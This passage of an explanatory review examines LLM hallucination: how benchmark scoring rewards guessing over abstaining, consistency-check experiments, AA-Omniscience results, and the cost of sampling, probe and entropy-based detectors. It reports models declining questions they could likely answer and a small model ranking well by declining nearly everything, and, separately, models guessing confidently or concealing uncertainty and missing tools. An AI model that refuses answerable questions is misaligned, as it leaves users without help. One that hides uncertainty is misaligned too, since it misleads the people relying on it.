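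The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, declining may score worse than guessing, because the grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the count doesn't represent all evaluations. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, also includes a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who probably planted the bomb. The argument also fits some of the nine benchmarks less well, because a programmer can run a proposed software fix to see if it works, while a reader can't easily tell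 an invented date from a real one.

The way people report benchmark results can also encourage guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a model should ideally get as many questions right as possible while minimizing wrong answers, but developers often quote only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show what accuracy alone leaves out by testing two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

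| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the first case therefore came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

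The table also shows that GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its original answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right.

### Two answers and a consistency check

The *Nature* paper also tests whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a remedy for hallucination. The remedy is a minimal sampling-based detector:

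1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether the answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues applied this check to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. As a baseline without the check, they averaged the results of the same two answers, so chance differences between runs could not favour the results with or without it.

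The next table gives the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1. Subtracting that score from the accuracy gives the error rate, and the model declined the remaining questions. The published scores are rounded, so these figures could be off by about a point.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
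| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors and one-third of those made by Claude, which already declined many questions without it. The remaining answers were much more reliable. For GPT-5, the share of given answers that were right rose from 53% to 75%. But accuracy fell for every model, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason to reject the check.

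Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives points per 100 questions, again without and with the check.

| Model | Hidden penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

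With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, this raised Grok's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. These results are more encouraging than those of *Honesty over Accuracy*, which found that existing models hardly respond to a penalty in the prompt.

The models still didn't decline often enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

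### What the open rubric adds

The experiment supports penalizing errors more clearly than it supports stating the penalty. Even with a hidden penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score by 7 to 23 points. A benchmark could therefore reward the check by subtracting a point for each wrong answer, without changing its questions.

The open rubric makes a difference mainly at a penalty of zero, where the check lowered accuracy under the closed rubric but raised it slightly under the open one. However, the two results come from different procedures. Because declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, the open-rubric version had the model choose the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The gain of one or two points shows that a second answer can improve accuracy, but a developer competing on ordinary accuracy could use the same procedure without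 an open rubric. The open rubric lets a single system determine when to choose the better answer and when to decline.

The comparison also doesn't give both methods the same amount of computation. The check requires two answers and a judgement, while the alternative requires one answer. A model given the same extra computation might have improved in another way, such as by reasoning for longer. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56. According to the instructions released with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, Grok 4 accounted for $949.52 of this and Claude Opus 4.5 for $154.40. The instructions also list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results.

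A more serious problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 21% to 77% when the prompt told it to guess. If one sentence can change a model's behaviour that much, its score when the prompt states penalties for errors may be a poor guide to how it behaves when the prompt doesn't. A developer could train a model to follow stated penalties perfectly and to guess whenever none are mentioned.

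The company running a chatbot could reduce this problem by putting a threshold in its standing instructions to the model, so that users wouldn't need to. Evaluators could also keep some closed-rubric questions and score them with penalties suited to each subject, which would test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues see value in such tests but warn that comparing different harms is difficult.

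### Whether incentives explain the guessing

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reject the view that incentives explain hallucinations. They argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, learn only which words go together and have no access to the world those words describe. Where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with something that sounds right. They say it can't withhold an answer because it only ever produces the next word. In their view, rewards can make hallucinations less frequent but can't remove the cause.

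One proposed remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. Its developers report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence for external checks where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that training can't work.

A transformer can say "I don't know" even though it must always produce words. The main question is whether it can learn to say this mostly when its answer would be wrong. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that a model can, at least partly, since it was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer and about 9% of those it answered only when pushed. Tests by Kadavath and colleagues, in which a model learned to predict which questions it would get right, also support this. Still, GPT-5-mini answered 21% of all questions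 wrongly even when it was free to decline, so Ackermann and Emanuilov could be right that many errors would remain under better incentives.

A narrower doubt is whether benchmark scores influence training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. As evidence that the benchmarks get attention, they note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of them. But they don't identify a training decision that an accuracy score changed, and they concede in their blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

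OpenAI's releases are mixed evidence on whether accuracy scores discourage caution. The company released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from making a model more cautious. But Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released two days after the *Nature* paper, combined record accuracy on AA-Omniscience with very frequent guessing. Neither case shows why OpenAI trained the model as it did.

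Scoring may also affect behaviour more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks and extends it to reward models, which grade a model's responses during post-training. If a reward model gives "I don't know" a low grade, training will discourage abstention even if nobody looks at a leaderboard. But a developer could fix this by changing its own reward, as in the methods that reward abstention or accurate confidence, without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

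### Whether users would accept more abstention

The incentive to guess may also come from customers. In Live Science, Xing argues that people are used to confident answers to nearly everything and would quickly leave ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their queries. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to let models guess, no matter how benchmarks scored the guesses.

Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate, based on the preprint's analysis, of how often a chatbot would need to decline, but the preprint makes no such estimate. Its 20% figure is a hypothetical example about birthdays in pretraining data. Many requests to a chatbot, such as editing a letter, don't depend on obscure facts, and a web search can answer many of the others. The evidence about users is also limited to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where Xing saw people engage less with displays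 that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident ones, even when the latter proved inaccurate.

The two-answer experiment gives a better idea of the tradeoff users would face. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, and GPT-5 lost about one for every four. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for, and someone looking for ideas might reasonably prefer the guesses.

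Xing also objects that estimating uncertainty requires a model to consider several possible responses, which would be too expensive for a free or cheap chatbot, though worthwhile in medicine or finance. This objection applies to the consistency check, but a model trained to abstain can decline on its first attempt, and an open rubric adds only a sentence or two to the question.

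## What laboratories have deployed and how often their models still guess

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI published hallucination test results for three model releases. It disclosed much more about how often the models make mistakes than about how it trained them to make fewer. Google has said less about hallucination in the documents that accompany its models. Outside tests provide some of the missing information, because anyone can count how often a model declines to answer without knowing how its developer trained it.

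### OpenAI's tests since GPT-5

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on typical ChatGPT conversations and on SimpleQA. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test on harder material, using de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model responds to the same conversation, and OpenAI measures how often the response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

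OpenAI used the same test for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvement at settings where the model reasons very little before answering. OpenAI warns that error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations prone to hallucination.

A low rate of repeated errors means little on its own, because a confabulation changes when someone asks again, and even the model that made the original mistake would often not repeat it. Comparing two models on the same conversations is more useful, since both get a fresh attempt. If the newer one repeats fewer flagged errors, it probably no longer makes some of the consistent errors that older models shared.

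In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the models' factual error rates, as measured by a grading model with web access, on three sets of prompts: typical ChatGPT prompts that call for many facts, conversations with flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

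None of these measures counts abstentions, so a model that declined every prompt would get a perfect score. The improvements since GPT-5.5 could come from better knowledge, better searching, shorter answers or more caution, and error rates alone can't separate these. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for GPT-5 were more informative because they showed how often each model declined.

OpenAI has one measure of whether models disclose their uncertainty. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had Sol and GPT-5.5 each write new final responses to past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automatic grader to label the responses for various kinds of misbehaviour. From the difference between the two models, OpenAI predicted that Sol would show 10% less "concealed uncertainty" than GPT-5.5. The label presumably covers responses that hide uncertainty expressed in the model's reasoning.

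A 10% reduction is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. At that level, about one category in ten would appear to change even if none had.

The results for missing search tools are clearer. OpenAI gave models a task that normally requires a search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message disclosed this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions against deception that it includes in its own products, so both models may do better in ChatGPT.

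OpenAI has disclosed little about how it achieved any of this. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it says it teaches the model to understand the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, through many examples of the principles applied to real situations. In that account, OpenAI doesn't mention a reward for abstaining or for stating accurate confidence. The hallucination sections of the three documents also don't describe a detector that compares several answers to the same question. OpenAI could still be using any of these methods.

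OpenAI does check for misuse and misaligned actions while people use its models, but these checks don't look for invented facts. It monitors every session in which outside users have Astra operate tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, a mid-priced model in the same family, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop a response partway through.

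### What Google has published

Mashable criticised Google for leaving hallucination data out of the system cards for its Gemini models. It thinks users need this information to judge the output. A Google spokesperson replied that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort and that accuracy needed to be balanced with creativity. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's newest models, contains a long risk assessment organized around misuse and loss of control. Its headings include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

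Google researchers built FACTS, the factual accuracy benchmark on which GPT-5 did better with web search than from memory. Hacks/Hackers reports that even the best models got about a third of the facts wrong when Google published it in December 2025. Google has also made some public statement about how Argon hedges. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, tested Google's wording with 20 prompts but did not rank models.

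### An outside test of guessing

AA-Omniscience counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so it can show when a model avoids errors by declining to answer. Its net score subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

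Models take the test without any tools. Memory still matters for chatbots that can search the web because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to know what to search for. Their example is a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence".

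On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new edition, v1.1. It removed questions that it had made public or that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or faulty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v1.1 has 3,000 private questions, and each model gets one attempt at each.

Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so some models must have dropped much more than others. Old scores are still a reasonable guide to how models did in general, but a poor guide to how a particular model would do on the new questions.

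Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads the current edition by a wide margin. Artificial Analysis reports that, at maximum effort, the model answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score in October, at 48.

Subtracting Fable's net score from its accuracy gives an error rate of about 12%. It didn't answer 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. At the two next-highest effort settings, accuracy is 78% and 77%, and the hallucination rate is about 59% and 57%. With more reasoning, the model answers slightly more questions correctly, but it doesn't seem much more likely to decline the rest.

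Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. An upper limit on Argon's accuracy follows from the October results. Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48, so Argon's was no higher. If a model has an accuracy of A% and a hallucination rate of 4%, its net score is

$$A - 0.04\,(100 - A)$$

which reaches 48 when A is 50. Unless Argon's result has changed since October, then, it answers at most about half of the questions correctly. It answers about 2% wrongly and declines nearly all the rest.

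Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Fable, run at different effort settings, holds the top three places on the current leaderboard. The lowest of the three scores 77%, so Astra's accuracy is at most 77%. How often Astra guesses is less clear, and the closest evidence is for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared with Argon on the older edition in September.

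The table puts these results together. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from rounded numbers. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers. The Argon figures for v1.1 assume the highest accuracy it could have.

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈87% |
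| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | ≈50% | ≈2% | ≈48% | 4% | ≈48 | ≈96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 63% | ≈19% | ≈18% | 51% | 43 | ≈77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1 | 50% | ≈8% | ≈42% | 15% | 42 | ≈86% |

GPT-6 Astra and Argon had almost the same net score in September, but Astra gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions and about 11 more wrong ones. These differences nearly cancel out in the net score, though a user might not consider them an even trade.

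In the current edition, if each wrong answer loses L points, Fable scores 79 − 12L and Argon scores 50 − 2L. The scores are equal when L is about 2.9, so Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. At roughly that penalty, a user would want answers only when the model is at least 75% sure. If Argon's accuracy is below 50%, the penalty would have to be even higher for Argon to score better.

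Argon's hallucination rate dropped from 15% to 4% between September and the current board. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since each rate is based on well over a thousand questions that Argon didn't answer correctly. The new questions may have lowered the rate. Google may also have changed the model, which was still being rolled out to selected users when Artificial Analysis first tested it. Google updated Argon's model card two weeks later, on 13 October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

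### When caution becomes excessive

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer too often. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. Its name suggests about 1.7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, so it has little room to store facts.

Suppose such a model answers 5% of the questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 8%, it gets 7.6% of the questions wrong and declines the other 87.4%. Its net score is −2.6, and only about 40% of the answers it gives are right. The rate looks good because it divides the wrong answers by nearly the whole test. For Fable, it divides them by only a fifth of the test, which contains the hardest questions for that model. A small model can therefore rank near the top of this list by declining almost every question.

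Argon is clearly not that kind of model, since it gets about half the questions right. But it may be declining questions it could answer correctly. Its accuracy on the older edition was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier and generally weaker Google model. Argon seems unlikely to have less knowledge than Gemini.

A more favourable explanation is that Argon gave up only lucky guesses. GPT-5-mini got only about 9% of the extra SimpleQA questions it answered when told to guess right. If Argon did equally badly on the 42% of questions it didn't answer in September, guessing would add about 4 points to its accuracy and 38 points to its error rate, lowering its net score from 42 to about 8. Losing 4 points of accuracy to avoid that many errors would be worthwhile for most purposes, and it would account for most of the gap with the earlier model.

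The published results don't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require making Argon answer the questions it declined, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If it got more than half of them right, it would be declining too often even by the net score, but if it got only one in ten right, declining them would look justified.

Results also varied by domain, and in November 2025 no model led in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. A model that is suitably cautious on average could still guess too often about medicine and decline to answer too often about history.

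### What the differences show about company choices

These numbers are weak evidence that Google prefers caution and that Anthropic and OpenAI prefer to answer, because the same benchmark would have suggested almost the opposite a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates: Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26% or 28% (they give both figures), followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. The rates for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high as Haiku's.

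Models from the same company also differ widely. Haiku, the smallest of those three Claude models, hallucinated at little more than half the rate of the other two. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than gpt-5-thinking. Companies may well tune each model separately, or the same training may affect large and small models differently. Either way, a single model's hallucination rate is weak evidence of its maker's general preference.

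Google's change of direction is the easiest to interpret. On the older edition, the hallucination rate fell from above 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 15% for Argon. More knowledge can't explain the last part of that drop, because Argon was less accurate than the model before it. Google must have done something to make Argon decline to answer more often. It could have rewarded abstention, trained the model on examples of it, or changed how the model reasons before it answers. The test results are consistent with all three.

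Anthropic's leading models improved in another way, by knowing the answers to many more questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and a net score only slightly above zero, which implies that it got about a third of the questions right and about a third wrong. Fable 5.2 gets only about 12% wrong on a newer and slightly harder set, even though its hallucination rate is higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus. The results don't show whether Anthropic trained Fable with anything like Kadavath and colleagues' method.

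Companies now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because AA-Omniscience counts towards a general ranking they care about, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

The formula has an odd effect on models that already know a lot, though. Fable's results contribute about 10.04 points to its Index score:

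$$0.10 \times 79 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{21}\right) \approx 10.04$$

If Fable declined one more question in every hundred instead of getting it wrong, the contribution would rise to 10.28. If it answered that question correctly instead, the contribution would rise to 10.25. If it correctly answered a question it currently declines, the contribution would fall to 10.00, because Fable's hallucination rate would rise. These differences are tiny and depend on rounded figures, but unlike the net score, this score would give a developer who optimized it closely a reason to train the model to abstain rather than to learn more answers.

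Commercial considerations could also lead companies to favor either guessing or abstaining. A company that expects most people to use its chatbot with web search may not care much how the model behaves without it. One that sells access to other businesses may want a model that abstains by default rather than guessing, because those businesses can't always check the answers. Neither Google nor OpenAI has explained its models' results on AA-Omniscience in these terms, so this is speculation.

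A test of this kind also cannot identify the mechanism behind an abstention. A system that drafted ten hidden answers and returned "I don't know" when they disagreed would look the same from the outside as a model trained to decline at once. The sampling system would probably be slower and use more computation, but these are poor clues when models already reason at length. Artificial Analysis found that Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task across the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the difference might come from Argon checking its own answers. But most of the Index consists of long tasks in coding, science and office work, so the figure is very weak evidence of what Argon does when asked for a fact.

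## What repeated sampling costs and how far the cost can be cut

A system that drafts ten hidden answers has to generate and compare them while the user waits. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, though they say five or so samples are usually enough. They think the added reliability will often be worth more than "the extra pennies per query". Two of the researchers on that paper, Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, also worked on *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), which puts the increase at 5 to 10 times and calls it "a major hurdle" to practical adoption.

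Whether repeated sampling is affordable depends on what one answer costs. Suppose a company charges $10 for every million tokens a model writes. A 30-token answer costs $0.0003, and ten more cost $0.003. GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, so one response of that length would cost $0.27 and ten more would cost $2.70. The extra samples cost ten times as much as the original answer in both cases, but $2.70 is much harder to justify for a warning that may never appear. Sampling with the reasoning turned off could save money, but the detector would then measure the uncertainty of a weaker process than the one that produced the answer.

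### Comparisons and waiting time

Ten answers form 45 pairs. The entailment model may have to check each pair in both directions, so comparing every answer with every other takes up to 90 checks.

Semantic entropy usually needs far fewer comparisons because it groups answers greedily, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group and stopping at the first match. If all ten answers agree, that takes 9 comparisons, or 18 checks. If they form groups of seven, two and one, and the first answer belongs to the largest group, it takes 11 or 12 comparisons. If all ten differ in meaning, it takes all 45. Farquhar and colleagues can therefore describe the number of comparisons as close to linear in practice, although in the worst case it grows with the square of the number of answers.

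Long texts take more computation to check. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment contained about seven claims on average. With six questions per claim and three answers to each question, checking a seven-claim biography takes 126 short answers, besides splitting the text into claims and writing the questions.

Running the samples in parallel removes most of the delay but none of the computation. If the main answer and ten samples start together, the user waits for the slowest of the eleven and then for the comparisons. Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, but a system that might withhold the answer can't show any of it until the check finishes.

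Machine time may grow more slowly than the number of samples. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), eight models running on four GPUs wrote calls to software tools in response to 1,240 requests. Generating one answer per request took about 40 minutes in total. Generating ten took 3 hours, only about 4.5 times as long, probably because the software running the models could read each request once and process several answers together.

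The computation required for repeated sampling grows fastest for agents, in which a model takes many steps with outside tools. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that k samples at each of T steps require about k × T generations, so ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500. Repeating a whole run may be impossible, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the conditions for the next one. Lin, Lan and colleagues say that deployed systems therefore favour signals that need little computation, such as stated confidence, but for this they cite research papers about the methods, not accounts of products.

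Signals that take little compute can also be poor. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Lin, Lan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B state its chance of success during runs of up to 50 steps. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.53, while a formula based only on the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.76. On much shorter question-answering runs, stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the formula did, but the difference could have been chance.

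### Getting more from fewer samples

The usual discrete estimate of semantic entropy is crude with only a few samples. Two answers that agree give an entropy of zero, the same as ten that agree, and two that disagree give 0.69. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) instead treat each sample as evidence about an entropy they cannot observe directly.

Their Bayesian estimator starts with a prior belief about how the model's probability might be spread over K possible meanings, and updates it with each sample. If c_j of the N samples have meaning j, the expected entropy is

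$$E[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

Here α sets the strength of the prior, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers. With three possible meanings and an α of 1, the expected entropy is 0.83 before any sampling. Two agreeing samples lower it only to 0.78, and ten to 0.47. Two disagreeing samples raise it to 0.88.

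The estimator also uses the probability that the model gave each answer. If the model gives the wording "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning it expresses must have a probability of at least 0.9. With three possible meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.39. The estimator rules out every distribution that gives a meaning less than its minimum probability, so it can be useful with a single sample.

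Since the number of possible meanings is unknown, the estimator averages over the numbers of meanings found in a separate set of 200 questions. It also calculates the posterior variance of the entropy. In the adaptive version, the system keeps sampling until this variance falls to a chosen level, so harder questions get more samples.

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. The table averages their AUROC results over the 12 combinations when every question gets the same number of samples.

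| Method | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimator | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy with length-adjusted probabilities | 0.685 | 0.765 |

With two samples, the Bayesian estimator performs nearly as well as the usual estimators do with five. When they all use five samples, most of its advantage is gone.

Ciosek and colleagues report in the abstract of the journal version that their method needs 53% of the original method's samples to detect hallucinations equally well. Another version of the paper gives 59%. At either figure, a detector that used ten samples would still need five or six. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also stop sampling early, and report needing about 50% fewer samples than existing methods when the budget is small.

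Adaptive stopping saves computation but adds some waiting time, because the system has to examine the samples it has before deciding whether to draw another and so can't generate them all at once. The Bayesian estimator also relies on the answers' probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide.

### Replacing the samples with a probe

Kossen and colleagues avoid sampling during use altogether. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token), to predict what the semantic entropy would have been. The training has four steps:

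1. The model answers a question with the randomness turned off. Software saves the activations from one layer, at the last token of either the question or the answer.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times with the randomness turned on, and software calculates the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Software picks the cutoff that best divides the entropies into a high group and a low group, minimizing the squared distances from each group's average.
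4. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, learns to predict whether a question belongs to the high group.

From then on, the system needs to generate only one answer, with almost no extra computation. Nobody has to supply correct answers for the training. A probe that reads the end of the question is slightly less accurate, but it can work before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to decide whether to search the web.

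The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Kossen and colleagues then compared how well they detected wrong answers with how well similar probes did when trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong. On the kinds of question used in training, the two did about equally well, with average differences in AUROC of no more than 0.03. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers.

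One experiment suggests that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty, not only to the type of question. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although its training had included no such passages. However, prediction was unusually good on the biomedical questions, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned to recognize yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

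A probe needs access to the model's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have but the companies that run them do. OpenAI already uses classifiers that read the internal activity of GPT-5.6 Sol as part of its safety checks, so a large company can run something similar in production.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, apply the idea to individual claims within a long answer. They sampled 20 other answers to each prompt and labelled each claim with the share that contradicted it, counting only the answers that mentioned it. They trained a probe with about 25 million parameters to find the claims and predict these shares. The probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes.

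The AUROC was 0.908 to 0.944 across five models, but this measures how well the probe predicts disagreement between samples, not whether the claims are true. In a more informative test, people checked 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. Removing the fifth of claims that the probe rated riskiest cut the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. SelfCheckGPT, with ten samples, cut it only to 16.1%. The comparison favours the probe because SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues designed to score individual sentences, had to give every claim in a response the same score.

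Han, Band and colleagues also report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that simple probes on one long answer perform about as well as compute-intensive methods that need many answers.

### Using the probabilities of one answer

An operator without access to activations may still see the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Their entropy shows how uncertain the model was at each point in the answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average of these entropies with the highest one into a calibrated entropy score, or CES:

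$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

F(x) is the share of token entropies in a set of reference answers that are at or below x. If a new answer's average token entropy is above 60% of the reference values and its highest is above 95%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. The reference answers can be ones a judge found free of hallucinations, or simply a collection of the model's answers.

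Villani and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten models and eight question sets. CES had an average rank of 6.29, compared with 6.16 for the best method, and its difference from semantic entropy was not statistically significant. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight sets for two of the models. Perplexity is an older measure based on the average log probability of the tokens. Kernel language entropy resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups.

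| Method | Needs several answers | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, without labelled answers | No | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Yes | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | Yes | 0.675 | 0.640 |

CES barely improves on perplexity, and no method does well. The results also conflict with those of Ciosek and colleagues, who found an average AUROC of 0.637 for the probability of a single answer, well below the 0.765 for discrete semantic entropy with five samples. The models and the grading differed, and Ciosek and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, which tends to fall as answers get longer. One answer's probabilities can evidently replace repeated sampling in some settings, but assuming so without a test would be risky. Villani and colleagues also warn that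 their score is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens.

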